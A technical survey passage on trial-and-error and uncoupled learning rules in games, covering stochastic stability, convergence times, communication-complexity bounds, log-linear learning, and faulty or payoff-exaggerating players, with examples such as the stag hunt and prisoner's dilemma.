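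With m identical cores, the heaviest load at any equilibrium is at most 2m/(m + 1) times the lowest possible maximum load. With ten cores, each task therefore gets at least 55 per cent of the speed its weight would give it on a core carrying that lowest possible maximum.

The simulated example has two identical cores, two large tasks of weight 1.5 and two small ones of weight 1. Every split into two pairs is an equilibrium:

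| Split | Loads | Speed of a large task | Speed of a small task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large tasks together, small tasks together | 3 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One large and one small task on each core | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Total speed is 2 either way, but the second split has a lower maximum load. For the plain rule, the minimum tree total is 6.5 for the balanced split and 6.67 for the uneven one, excluding a step common to both, so the balanced split is stable. Chasparis adds the payoffs along each tree when, by his lemmas, he should add their reciprocals, but the ranking is the same. With the aspiration factor, both minimum totals are 1/h + 3.67, so he finds both kinds of split stable.

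In his simulations, the plain rule came to favour the balanced split, while the new rule gave equal weight to both splits. The aspiration factor therefore doesn't help here, and it makes the result worse for someone who wants to keep the maximum load down. If satisfactory moves in fact carry no penalty, the new rule would even favour the uneven split, because a small task earning 0.4 is the easiest to dislodge.

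### How much noise the rule can filter

Chasparis argued for filtering in his 2017 paper on plain automata. Baseline and aspiration rules act directly on a measured payoff, while an automaton acts on a strategy that many payoffs have shaped. Theorem 1 supports this argument. An error changes how far the strategy moves but never its direction, because the action just played always gains probability. Measurement errors cannot dislodge a player that has settled, whereas in aspiration learning they kept driving settled hunters away from the stag.

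Theorem 1 allows errors of a fixed size, but they must be bounded. Every measured payoff must stay above h, and s times the payoff must stay below 1. In the stag hunt, where the smallest payoff is 0.1, errors must therefore be smaller than 0.1 − h. That rules out normally distributed errors, which sample experimentation can handle.

The results about which states are stable require much more. In Theorems 2 to 4, the errors must be smaller than δ, the distance within which a state counts as settled, and δ itself goes to zero, so these theorems describe vanishing noise. The limits are also taken in a fixed order, with trembles vanishing first, then δ and the noise, then the step size, and finally h. The proof of Theorem 2 swaps two of these limits on the grounds that the limits involved are finite, which is not generally enough to justify the swap.

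Noise that does not vanish can defeat the purpose of the floor. Suppose a player aspires to 0.50, the payoff of its usual action, and another action pays 0.45, with errors spread evenly between −0.09 and 0.09. The worse action then produces a reading above 0.50 in 22 per cent of periods, and each time the player reinforces it by the full reading, which averages 0.52. Its average reinforcement is therefore at least 0.11, however small h is. The proofs of Theorems 3 and 4 both depend on equilibria becoming ever harder to leave as h shrinks, which no longer holds for such an action. In the stag hunt, the permitted errors are too small to cause this problem, since a hunter who switches from (A,A) to B loses 0.2.

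## How rare exploration must be, and how long the wait is

Stochastic stability describes a limit, but a designer has to choose a specific value of ε. Taupin writes in his 2023 internship report, *Algorithmes distribués pour la théorie des jeux*, that a large ε makes play unstable and a small one makes it very slow.

### The stag hunt at a usable rate

Under the two-mood rule, the stag outcome, (A,A), and the hare outcome, (B,B), last equally long, but discontent hunters settle at them with probabilities of order ε^1.0 and ε^1.2 per period. The ratio of time at (A,A) to time at (B,B) is therefore about

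ε^1.0 / ε^1.2 = ε^(−0.2).

At ε = 0.01 this ratio is 2.5, and raising it to 10 requires ε = 0.00001. With c = 2, a content hunter experiments with probability ε², which is then about once in ten billion periods. If the hunters act once a second, a pair at (B,B) waits about 160 years on average before either tries anything else. The search that follows lasts about a day and a half and leads to the stag ten times out of eleven.

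This calculation keeps only the leading power of ε in each probability. It assumes every experiment leaves both hunters discontent, and it omits the constant factors, which cancel here because a random search is equally likely to produce any of the four profiles. The exact solution at ε = 0.01 gave shares of 61 and 27 per cent, a ratio of 2.3, so the approximation is close.

The ratio depends only on ε, while the wait also depends on c. The theorem requires c to be at least the number of players. For two players, however, the resistance calculation works with any c above 1.0 if the designer knows that the best total is at least 1.0. With c = 1.5 and the same ε, the ratio stays at about 10, but the average wait at (B,B) falls from 160 years to six months.

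### More players and smaller gaps

Suppose the best profile's total payoff exceeds that of its closest rival by g. To spend R times as long at the best profile as at the rival, the players need ε = R^(−1/g), and each then experiments about once in R^(c/g) periods. For R = 10 and c equal to the number of players:

| Players | Gap g | ε needed | Periods between one player's experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
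| 2 | 0.4 | 0.003 | 10⁵ |
| 2 | 0.2 | 10⁻⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 0.2 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁵⁰ |

Halving the gap squares the wait. A designer who knows the range of payoffs can use this to advantage by stretching them. Subtracting 0.1 from every payoff in the stag hunt and doubling the result keeps all payoffs between 0 and 1 and moves the game from the second row to the first. (At ε = 0.003 the approximation is rougher and somewhat overstates the ratio.)

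Adding players also increases the number of profiles exponentially. At ε = 10⁻⁵, if a thousand profiles were each 0.2 worse than the best one, play would spend about a hundred times as long in them combined as in the best one. More players also slow the search, because all n must accept their payoffs before any of them is disturbed again. If ten players earn 0.5 each at the best profile, the probability of settling there is of order ε⁵ per period, or 10⁻²⁵ at the same ε.

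### Letting exploration fade

Players can also lower ε over time, so that they experiment often at first and less often later. Taupin and colleagues analyse such schedules using results from simulated annealing, an optimization method that gradually reduces the randomness of its moves. If ε_k is the value in period k, the probability of being outside the states with the lowest stochastic potential goes to zero exactly when the sum of ε_k^Γ over all periods is infinite. Γ is the resistance of the hardest exit players must make to avoid getting stuck.

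Their theorem also covers the two-mood rule. In the stag hunt with c = 2, the hardest such exit takes one experiment, so Γ = 2 and ε_k can shrink like 1/√k. Each hunter then experiments with probability 1/k, which is the schedule that barely satisfied Menon and Baras's condition.

The theory also shows that, for a run of known length N, the best schedule makes the probability of ending in a wrong outcome fall like N^(−α). The exponent α is the smallest ratio, across all wrong outcomes, of an outcome's excess stochastic potential to the resistance of leaving it. For (B,B) this ratio is 0.2/2 = 0.1. At that rate, cutting the probability of error to a tenth takes ten billion times as many periods, the same factor as with a fixed ε. With a schedule, the designer doesn't have to choose ε in advance, but convergence is still slow because the gap in stochastic potential is small.

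Taupin and colleagues consider polynomial rates slow in practice. They suggest that an exponentially decreasing ε might do better, although it would lose the guarantee of convergence.

### Why no rule can be fast in every game

Some of the delay is unavoidable. In *How Long to Equilibrium?*, Hart and Mansour (2010) proved lower bounds on the number of bits that players must exchange to reach a Nash equilibrium through any uncoupled procedure. The players see one another's actions and may use them as a code, and the bounds hold regardless of their incentives.

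The conference version, Hart and Mansour (2007), *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, gives the exact claims. If a procedure ends either at a pure Nash equilibrium or with a correct announcement that there is none, in every game with n players and two actions each, then it needs at least on the order of 2ⁿ bits in the worst case. The players exchange n bits per period, so this takes at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n periods. The value of 2ⁿ/n is about 36 million for thirty players and 23 trillion for fifty.

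The proof turns a hard problem into a game. The players form two teams, and each team has a secret list of action profiles. Everyone on a team earns 2 if the current profile is on the team's list. Otherwise, two of its members play matching pennies for payoffs of 0 and 1, and the rest earn 0. If the profile is missing from either list, one of the matching-pennies players on that team wants to switch, so the pure equilibria are exactly the profiles on both lists. Finding a pure equilibrium, or learning that none exists, therefore shows whether the two lists overlap. Computer scientists had already proved that two parties with lists drawn from 2ⁿ items must exchange 2ⁿ bits in the worst case to find this out.

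These games have payoffs of only 0, 1 and 2, so the difficulty doesn't come from small gaps between payoffs. Maximizing welfare in them is just as hard. A profile on both lists gives everyone 2, the highest payoff in the game, so once the players have found a welfare-maximizing profile, they need only one more exchange to learn whether the lists overlap.

Finding an equilibrium can require a lot of communication even when the players know that one exists. Hart and Mansour prove a lower bound of order 2^(n/2) bits for games in which every improvement path is finite and each player has four actions, all of which are weakly acyclic. The bound also applies to completely uncoupled rules, because a player who knows its payoff function and sees all actions can work out its own payoffs and follow any such rule. To recognize an equilibrium, each player needs only one extra bit per period to announce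 whether it is playing a best reply. The bounds above are for deterministic procedures, but Hart and Mansour obtain similar bounds for randomized ones.

In a *correlated* equilibrium, each player follows a private recommendation from a common random source, and nobody gains by disobeying. Players can reach one with communication that grows only polynomially in n, so the size of the payoff tables doesn't explain the difficulty.

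Later papers proved similar bounds for easier versions of the problem. *The Communication Complexity of Local Search* (2018) extends the exponential bound for pure equilibria to exact potential games. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves an exponential bound even when a small fraction of the players may do as they like and the rest need only be close to a best reply. For potential games with two actions per player, *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2020) proves a bound of 2^Ω(√n) even when players may randomize, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to the square root of n.

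### Radio channels, an easier case

These are worst cases, and engineers often face easier games. *Performance Analysis of Trial and Error Algorithms* (Gaveau, Le Martret and Assaad, 2017) studies radio users who each pick a channel, with at least as many channels as users. A user earns 1 if it is alone on its channel and 0 if it shares. A user that finds a free channel gains without hurting anyone, so the problem can be solved one user at a time.

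An exact calculation is difficult even with three users and three channels, because the four-mood rule then has 373,248 states. Gaveau and colleagues merge states that differ only in which user is on which channel, and drop the least likely transitions. They then calculate how long users take to reach an interference-free assignment and how much of their time they spend there.

They conclude from these numerical results that the waiting time grows polynomially with the number of users under the efficient four-mood rule, but exponentially under the two-mood rule. The share of time the two-mood rule spends at the best assignment also falls exponentially. With few users, both rules take about equally long to reach the best assignment, but the four-mood rule is better at staying there.

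The comparison uses the same ε for both rules, which favours the four-mood rule. At ε = 0.01 with ten users, a user under the four-mood rule experiments once in 100 periods. Under the two-mood rule, c must be at least ten, so a user experiments at most once in 10²⁰ periods. The two-mood rule could use a larger ε, but would then be less selective.

More choices also slow learning. *Distributed Power Allocation with SINR Constraints Using Trial and Error Learning* (2012) reports simulations in which three transmitters choose among four channels and six to ten power levels, with ε = 0.02. The transmitters took longer to first reach equilibrium when there were more channels or power levels. The settings they used before then were only slightly inefficient, which may matter more to a network operator than the time taken to reach equilibrium.

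### Improved trial-and-error learning

Taupin and colleagues also tried to make the four-mood rule faster, using the fact that payoffs cannot exceed 1. As in their version of the two-mood rule, a player who earns 1 stops experimenting. Players can also accept very good payoffs almost at once. The designer has more freedom in choosing the acceptance exponents F and G. The original rule kept F below 1/(2n) and G below 1/2. The new one requires only that F stay at or below F₀/n and G below G₀, where F₀ + G₀ is at most 1, so the designer can set F₀ close to 1 by making G₀ small.

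In interdependent games, players are still certain to end up at a profile that gives everyone a payoff of 1, if one exists. If none exists and F and G are downward-sloping straight lines, the rule selects profiles by the same criteria as the original.

The looser bounds can help a lot in the stag hunt. Under the original bounds, even with the steepest F, ε had to be about 1 in 40 million for the hunters to spend nine times as long at (A,A) as at (B,B). Doubling the slope of F, which the looser bounds allow, doubles the difference in stochastic potential and raises the required ε to about 1 in 7,000, ignoring constant factors. Leaving an equilibrium still takes two experiments, so the wait is on the order of 50 million periods, compared with more than 10¹⁵ under the original rule.

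When the best profile pays everyone 1, the gain is much larger, because players stop experimenting once they accept that profile, so ε no longer has to be small. Suppose the designer doubles all payoffs in the stag hunt, so that a shared stag is worth exactly 1. With ε = 0.1, two content hunters at (B,B) both try the stag in the same period about once in a hundred periods. Both then accept it and never experiment again.

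There is little evidence about speed in practice. Taupin and colleagues applied the new rule to channel assignment in a 2024 conference paper. Taupin writes that it outperformed the original in simulations, but his internship report omits the curves. The 2025 paper concentrates on proofs.

It also contains a version for noisy payoffs, which shows what noise adds to the wait. Each player holds its action for τ periods, averages its payoffs, and rounds the average down to a multiple of δ. It ignores any change to the same or a neighbouring multiple. For this to filter out enough noise, Taupin and colleagues set

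τ = τ₀ log(1/ε), with 2τ₀δ² ≥ 1.

Players must also be able to change each other's average payoffs by at least 3δ. Play then concentrates on profiles where nobody can gain more than 3δ by deviating and the average payoff per player is within 2δ of the best equilibrium's, or on profiles that pay everyone almost 1. In the stag hunt, a hare hunter's payoff changes by only 0.1 when its partner switches, so δ can be at most 1/30. That makes τ₀ at least 450, and at ε = 0.01 one step of the rule takes about 2,070 periods. Taupin and colleagues say that a δ small enough to identify the exact optimum would probably require unreasonably long averaging.

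### Log-linear learning: more information, shorter waits

Learning can be much faster when players have more information. In *log-linear learning*, one randomly chosen player updates its action each period while the others repeat theirs. The chosen player sees the payoff U_i that each of its actions a_i would give against the others' current actions, and picks a_i with probability proportional to e^(βU_i). A larger β makes the best reply more likely. In a potential game with potential φ, the long-run probability of a profile is exactly proportional to e^(βφ), so the profile with the highest potential is the most likely.

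For the stag hunt, β = 23 is enough to make the ratio between the two equilibria 10 to 1. Unfortunately, the favoured equilibrium is (B,B), which has the higher potential, so the hunters soon spend nine-tenths of their time hunting hares. The pair needs only about 200 periods to reach (B,B) and about 2,000 to leave it. A hunter who knows that a mistake would lower the payoff by 0.2 makes it about once in a hundred decisions, whereas under the two-mood rule experiments must be equally rare however much they lower the payoff.

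Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, proved the first time bound for this rule that covers all potential games. By "efficient" they mean having the highest potential, which need not mean the largest total payoff. Their theorem requires at least four actions per player and a potential scaled between 0 and 1. With N players and A actions each, the expected potential is within η of its maximum once the number of periods reaches

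(25N²A⁵ / 16π²) · e^(4β) · (log log A^N + log β + 2 log(4/η)).

The players must set β to roughly log(A^N/η) divided by the larger of η and Δ, where Δ is the gap between the potential's two highest values. The bound grows polynomially in 1/η once η is below Δ, whereas earlier bounds for special classes of games were exponential in 1/η. It still grows exponentially in N, except in games where only the number of players choosing each action matters.

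The bound is too large to be much use as an estimate of the wait. For ten players with four actions each, one best profile, and η and Δ both equal to 0.1, the theorem's condition gives β ≈ 175 and a bound of about 10³¹⁰ periods. The game has only about a million profiles, so players who could agree to try one per second would try them all in about twelve days. Actual play may be far faster than the bound. Maddux and colleagues leave lower bounds, which would show how tight this one is, to future work.

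The players can also manage with less information. In the binary version, the chosen player compares its current action with just one randomly drawn alternative, and the time bound is only eight times as long. This comes close to what a completely uncoupled player could learn by trying the alternative, but it still requires the other players to keep their actions fixed. The theorem also allows bounded errors in the payoffs, but it multiplies their size by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of players, so the errors must be tiny in large games.

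The missing information is a serious obstacle for a wind farm because the power a turbine would produce at other settings cannot be observed. Using each turbine's own output as its payoff does not generally create a potential game. Marginal-contribution payoffs would, but engineers cannot calculate them.

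## Players who do not follow the rule, and what no such rule can do

Nearly every guarantee so far assumes that all players follow the same rule. In practice, a turbine's controller can jam, or its owner may care more about that turbine's output than about the whole farm's. The two-mood rule maximizes the total payoff when everyone follows it. Shah and Marden studied what happens when one player does something else, then proved that every completely uncoupled rule has similar weaknesses.

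### One faulty player

Shah and Marden took two kinds of faulty player from earlier work by Jaleel, Abbas, Shamma and colleagues on mixed populations of learners. A *confused* player chooses at random every period, and a *stubborn* player always chooses the same action.

In any interdependent game, a single confused player keeps changing someone's payoff, and that person's discontent spreads to everyone else, as it does after an experiment. The interdependence that lets players escape from bad profiles therefore also stops them from settling at good ones. As ε goes to zero, the other players are discontent almost all the time, and the whole game turns into random play.

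In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each player gets 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0.8 and the other player gets nothing. With one confused player, the average total payoff falls from 1.0 to 0.75 in the limit. At ε = 0.01, the other player is discontent about 78 per cent of the time. A smaller ε makes this worse, as it did with noisy payoffs.

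A stubborn player, which never changes its action whatever it receives, causes a different problem. The two-mood rule favours a high total payoff because every player has to accept its payoff before play can settle. A stubborn player's payoff does not affect where play settles, so the rule favours a high total for the other players only. If the row player always cooperates, the column player compares only its own payoffs of 0.5 and 0.8 and settles on defection. The total is then 0.8 instead of 1.0, and the row player earns nothing.

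One might hope that the others would at least maximize the sum of their own payoffs. They do if the game among them is still interdependent, but a stubborn player can break the link between them. In Shah and Marden's example with three players, player 3 always plays B. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column, and their payoffs are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.9 |
| **B** | 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

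Players 1 and 2 could earn 0.9 between them at (A,B), but the rule leads them to (B,B), where they earn 0.2. As in the game with two turbines, nothing player 2 does affects player 1, so player 1 settles on the action that pays it 0.1 rather than 0. The margin is small, since the stochastic potential is 3c + 1.9 for (B,B) and 3c + 2.0 for (A,B). The full game is interdependent only because player 3 could affect player 1 by changing its action, but player 3 is stubborn and never changes it.

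Log-linear learning works better when one player never changes action. In a potential game, the other players then play a smaller potential game, and they still find the profile with the highest potential that the fixed action allows. But they need to know the payoffs their other actions would give.

### Two games that one player cannot tell apart

A better completely uncoupled rule would not solve the problem. Shah and Marden prove that no such rule copes with a stubborn player in every interdependent game. Their proof pairs the game above with another that player 1 cannot distinguish from it. For example, the second game could swap player 2's payoffs between the rows:

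| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| **B** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 |

The best profile is now (B,B), with a total of 1.0. In both games player 1 gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B, whatever player 2 does, so under any completely uncoupled rule player 1 behaves the same way in both. But to reach the best profile, player 1 would have to play A in the first game and B in the second, so the rule fails in at least one of them. A similar argument works for a confused player, with average payoffs in place of exact ones.

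### A player who wants more for itself

Faults are the main worry for an engineer who owns all the machines. When the machines have different owners, each owner may also gain by changing the rule its own machines follow. Napel's stubborn bargainers and the workers in the matching market are earlier examples of this under other rules.

The simplest change is to adjust one parameter. In Shah and Marden's version of the two-mood rule, a player accepts a payoff u with probability ε^(b(1−u)). The original rule has b = 1, and a smaller b makes a player easier to satisfy. If one player j uses b_j while all the others use b, the stable profiles maximize

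(sum of the others' payoffs) + (b_j / b) · U_j.

A player who is harder to satisfy counts for more, because the resistance of settling at a profile is the sum of b_i(1 − U_i) over all players, in which b_i is player i's weight. How often player j experiments makes no difference in the limit, as long as its c is at least the number of players.

If both players in the prisoner's dilemma use b = 1/2, they end up cooperating. If the row player switches to b = 1, its payoff counts twice. The weighted total is then 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 for mutual cooperation and 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for (B,A), where the row player defects alone. (B,A) becomes the only stable outcome, as it would with any weight above 5/3 on the row player's payoff.

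Shah and Marden keep b at or below 1, so a player whose partners already use b = 1 cannot gain weight this way. But a player who deviates from the rule can exceed that limit. In this game, using b = 2 against a partner with b = 1 also makes (B,A) the only stable profile.

A player can do even better by switching to a different rule. Shah and Marden adapt one from Pradelski and Young, in which the player never experiments while content. Instead, it sometimes becomes discontent for no outside reason, with probability ε^Φ(u). It accepts a new payoff with probability ε^Ψ(u). Φ increases with the payoff and Ψ decreases, so the player holds on to high payoffs and quickly abandons low ones. These are the probabilities for Shah and Marden's choice of functions in the prisoner's dilemma, at ε = 0.01:

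| Payoff | Abandons it in any one period | Accepts it when searching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.12% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 99% | 1.0% |

This player gives up on mutual cooperation after three periods on average, but keeps exploiting its partner for hundreds of periods. The partner, who follows the two-mood rule with b = 1, searches whenever it is disturbed and eventually accepts a payoff of zero. By a rough calculation, the pair spends nearly 60 per cent of the time at (B,A). The exploiter's payoff averages about 0.61 and its partner's 0.15, compared with about 0.45 each if both had followed the two-mood rule.

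In every interdependent game, if the others follow the two-mood rule, all stable profiles give the deviant its highest possible payoff in the game. To choose functions Φ and Ψ that achieve this, the deviant must know that payoff, the number of players, and the smallest gap between its own payoffs. At its highest payoff, Φ − Ψ must exceed n − 1, the most resistance that the other players can add by refusing their payoffs. One step below that payoff, Φ − Ψ must be negative.

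If both players use this rule, each walks away from whatever the other would accept. The state in which both are discontent is then the only stable one, and random play earns them 0.375 each. In the limit of small ε, the choice between the two rules gives these payoffs:

| | Two-mood rule | Exploiting rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Two-mood rule** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| **Exploiting rule** | 0.8, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |

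This is another prisoner's dilemma, with the choice of rule in place of the choice of action.

### Why every welfare-maximizing rule invites exaggeration

Shah and Marden's last theorem shows that no redesign can remove the problem. Suppose a completely uncoupled rule leads to welfare-maximizing profiles in every interdependent game when everyone follows it. Then there is at least one interdependent game in which a player gains by switching to another completely uncoupled rule.

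In the proof, the row player in the prisoner's dilemma follows F, except that it first replaces each payoff with another number. It leaves 0 unchanged and turns 0.2 into 0.01, 0.5 into 0.02 and 0.8 into 0.9. The order of the payoffs stays the same, but the row player now treats mutual cooperation as almost worthless.

| Profile | Row player's true payoff | Relabelled payoff | Column player's payoff | Total with relabelling |
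|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| (A,B) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| (B,A) | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| (B,B) | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.21 |

F uses only actions and payoffs, so play unfolds exactly as it would if both players followed F in a game with the relabelled payoffs. That game is also interdependent, because different payoffs still have different labels. By assumption, F therefore leads to (B,A), the profile with the largest relabelled total. The row player's true payoff there is 0.8, whereas applying F to the true payoffs would have led to (A,A) and a payoff of 0.5.

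Each player in effect reports how much it values an outcome through its reaction to its payoff, and nobody can check the report. The theorem guarantees a gain from exaggerating only in some games. In the stag hunt, for example, following the rule already leads both hunters to their highest payoff, so neither can gain by exaggerating.

### What uncoupled rules cannot do

The idea of two games that a player cannot tell apart comes from older theorems about reaching Nash equilibrium. These theorems rule out different kinds of convergence, which Talebi (2013) compares in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*. The strongest kind of convergence in play is *almost sure convergence*, in which, with probability one, the players eventually reach an equilibrium and play it forever. A weaker kind requires them to play an equilibrium only in a large share of periods, say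 99 per cent, so they may keep leaving it.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who adjust their mixed strategies (the probabilities they assign to their actions) smoothly and without randomness in continuous time. Each player sees everyone's current strategy but knows only its own payoff function. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no such adjustment rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game that has exactly one equilibrium.

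In one of their examples, three players have two actions each. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each plays either action with probability 50 per cent. A small change in player 3's payoffs moves player 1's equilibrium probability to, say, 51 per cent and leaves the others at 50. A rule that converges in the new game must keep player 1 still at the new equilibrium. But player 1's own payoffs haven't changed, so in the original game, with the others at 50, player 1 must also stay at 51 per cent rather than move back towards 50.

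The same holds for the other two players. The matrix that describes how small deviations evolve therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. Hart and Mas-Colell require all the eigenvalues to have negative real parts for convergence, which is impossible when they sum to zero.

Randomness helps, but players also need some memory. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, let players choose at random in discrete periods, with everyone seeing everyone's actions. If players react only to the last period, no rule that is uncoupled and stationary (the same in every period) guarantees almost sure convergence to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Their counterexample with two players has one pure equilibrium:

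| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

In every cell, at least one player is playing a best reply. That player must not move, because otherwise the rule would fail in another game, where the other player's payoffs make this cell the only equilibrium. From (A,A), for example, only the column player may move, and if it moves to C, the row player is still playing a best reply and stays at A. The players therefore cannot reach (C,C) from any other cell. This example depends on ties. When each player always has a unique best reply, remembering one period is enough with two players, but not with three.

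In every game that has a pure equilibrium, players can settle on one by remembering only the last two periods. A player repeats its action if it sees that nobody changed actions between those two periods and its own action is a best reply. Otherwise it chooses at random. Once the players repeat an equilibrium, they all stay there for good. If they repeat any other profile, at least one player is not best replying and soon changes its action, and then everyone searches again. The search is slow because the players have to reach the same equilibrium twice in a row by chance. With ten players, two actions each and one equilibrium, this takes on the order of a million periods.

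Simpler rules also rarely fail in large games, as the results of Johnston and colleagues suggested. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that, among games with a pure equilibrium and no payoff ties, the share in which best replies with inertia fail is at most e^(−cn). Here n is the number of players, c is some positive constant, and the bound holds if n grows much faster than the number of actions.

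Completely uncoupled players cannot wait for a repeated profile, because they do not see one another's actions. Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, proved that no completely uncoupled rule leads to almost sure convergence to pure equilibria in almost all games that have them. The difficulty is that a player's payoff does not show whether its action is a best reply, because the others may have moved since it last tried its alternatives. If it stops trying them, it may miss one that has become better, but if it never stops, play keeps leaving the equilibrium.

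The working paper *Completely Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (Babichenko, 2010) shows that no completely uncoupled rule with finite memory can guarantee, in almost all games that have a pure equilibrium, that the share of periods spent at one approaches 100 per cent. Babichenko also gives completely uncoupled rules that reach an approximate equilibrium almost surely. As Talebi points out, players can stay at an approximate equilibrium while they are still searching.

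These theorems are compatible with the guarantees for trial-and-error learning:

| Theorem | Rules covered | What it excludes | Why trial-and-error learning escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003 | Smooth, deterministic, without extra memory | Strategies that converge from every start in every game with one equilibrium | It is random, stores moods and baselines, and seeks only pure equilibria |
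| Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006 | Random, reacting only to the last period | Almost sure convergence to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one | Its baselines can be much older than one period, and it does not settle for good |
| Babichenko, 2012 | Completely uncoupled | Almost sure convergence to a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one | It never stops experimenting |
| Babichenko, 2010 | Completely uncoupled with finite memory | A share of equilibrium play that approaches 100 per cent | For a fixed ε, the share stays below 100 per cent |

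Players using the two-mood rule also never stop experimenting, and the rule is not designed to reach equilibria. Letting ε shrink does not contradict Babichenko's result either, because players experiment less often but never stop. They must also keep track of the current period, which takes unlimited memory. In Taupin and colleagues' version, players can stop experimenting for good, but only because they know the highest possible payoff in advance.

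Trial-and-error learning's guarantee requires interdependence or something like it. Talebi's overview includes another result of Babichenko's, that no completely uncoupled rule produces equilibrium play in nearly all periods in every game with a pure equilibrium. But if players also know how many of them there are, there is a rule that converges almost surely in all generic games with a pure equilibrium.

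### Messages

Shah and Marden suggest making learning more robust by using rules that do not rely on interdependence or by letting players communicate. Menon and Baras do both with one-bit mood messages.

Messages would solve the example in which player 3 is stubborn. Player 1 affects player 2's payoff, and player 2 could make player 1 discontent by broadcasting that it is discontent. The two would then have to settle together. From the all-discontent state, settling has resistance 1.1 at (A,B) and 1.8 at (B,B), so they would settle at (A,B), which pays them 0.9 in total.

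A confused player would still cause problems by repeatedly changing the others' payoffs. Messages also create a weakness, since a faulty player that always broadcasts discontent keeps everyone in range searching. The method of Kiremitci and colleagues has a similar weakness because players count the rounds in which everyone approves, so one player that never approves leaves all the counts at zero.

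Messages alone do not stop a selfish player from exaggerating its payoffs. A player that relabels its payoffs can also base its messages on the relabelled payoffs, and the others will see exactly what they would see if those payoffs were real. A selfish player therefore still has a reason to exaggerate under any rule that maximizes welfare using such messages. To prevent this, someone would have to measure the players' payoffs independently or change them, as a toll does. Independent measurement is possible in a wind farm, where the operator can read every turbine's meter, but not when the payoff is a person's satisfaction.

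### Richer memory for mixed equilibria

The 2003 theorem covers rules whose only memory is the current mixed strategy. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, give each player extra internal variables, which might hold a forecast of where its payoffs are heading. The player then adjusts its strategy x in response to its payoffs p plus a correction:

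dx/dt = f(x, p + φ(p, z)), dz/dt = g(p, z).

Here z is the extra memory. The correction φ must be able to vanish when payoffs are constant, so that an equilibrium remains a rest point. The rule is still uncoupled because it uses only the player's own payoffs.

With a suitable choice of g and φ, players can learn an equilibrium in which everyone randomizes over all actions, provided it is isolated and meets a regularity condition that holds in almost all games. This includes the kind of equilibrium in the three-player counterexample. The result also holds for players who see only their latest payoff. But convergence is local, so players have to start close enough to the equilibrium.

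The right choice also depends on the game. Toonsi and Shamma construct pairs of games for which no rule can learn the mixed equilibria of both. Some equilibria can be learned only if the extra variables are unstable on their own. They link the stability of these variables to the natural requirement that a player who faces constant payoffs should end up playing a best reply.

### Paths to equilibrium in every game

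One can also respond to the impossibility theorems by asking only whether satisficing players could reach an equilibrium at all. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) defines a *satisficing path* as a sequence of mixed-strategy profiles in which a player who is playing a best reply does not change strategy. The other players may switch to any strategy, including a worse one. The paper proves that in every finite game, there is such a path from any starting profile to a Nash equilibrium in at most n steps.

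In the first part of the proof, the dissatisfied players switch strategies at each step so that all of them stay dissatisfied and at least one more player becomes dissatisfied. This process can end in two ways.

1. Nobody is satisfied any more. All players are then free to move, and they jump to an equilibrium together.
2. Some players are satisfied, and the others cannot change that while remaining dissatisfied themselves. The dissatisfied players then move to an equilibrium of the smaller game among themselves, with the satisfied players' strategies fixed.

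In the second case, it remains to show that the satisfied players stay satisfied after the move. The new profile is the limit of profiles at which the other players are still dissatisfied. At each of those profiles, the satisfied players cannot gain by changing strategy. The most a player can gain depends continuously on the profile, so it is also zero for them at the new profile, which is therefore an equilibrium of the whole game.

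Matching pennies is an example of the first case. Suppose both players show heads, which satisfies the player who wants to match. The other player switches to showing tails 60 per cent of the time. That player is still dissatisfied, because always showing tails would do better, but now the matching player would also prefer tails. Both are then free to move, and they jump to the equilibrium, where each shows heads half the time. Under the mood rules, too, discontent spreads to everyone before the players settle on a better outcome.

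The theorem proves that a path exists but does not give players a way to find it. The final jump requires someone to know an equilibrium, and each player's move depends on everyone's payoffs. The moves are also not smooth, so the theorem does not contradict the 2003 result. For designers, the theorem means that players who stop when satisfied and otherwise search at random do not face the obstacle that stops best-reply rules in games where best replies cycle.

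A completely uncoupled player cannot see whether it is playing a best reply. It has to estimate this from its payoffs, so it would need some tolerance for error. Yongacoglu and colleagues do not know whether their theorem still holds when players stop at strategies that are only nearly best replies. The path may also need mixed strategies. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) gives a three-player game with a single pure equilibrium, which is strict. If the players use only pure strategies, no satisficing path leads to it from a profile where exactly two of them are satisfied.
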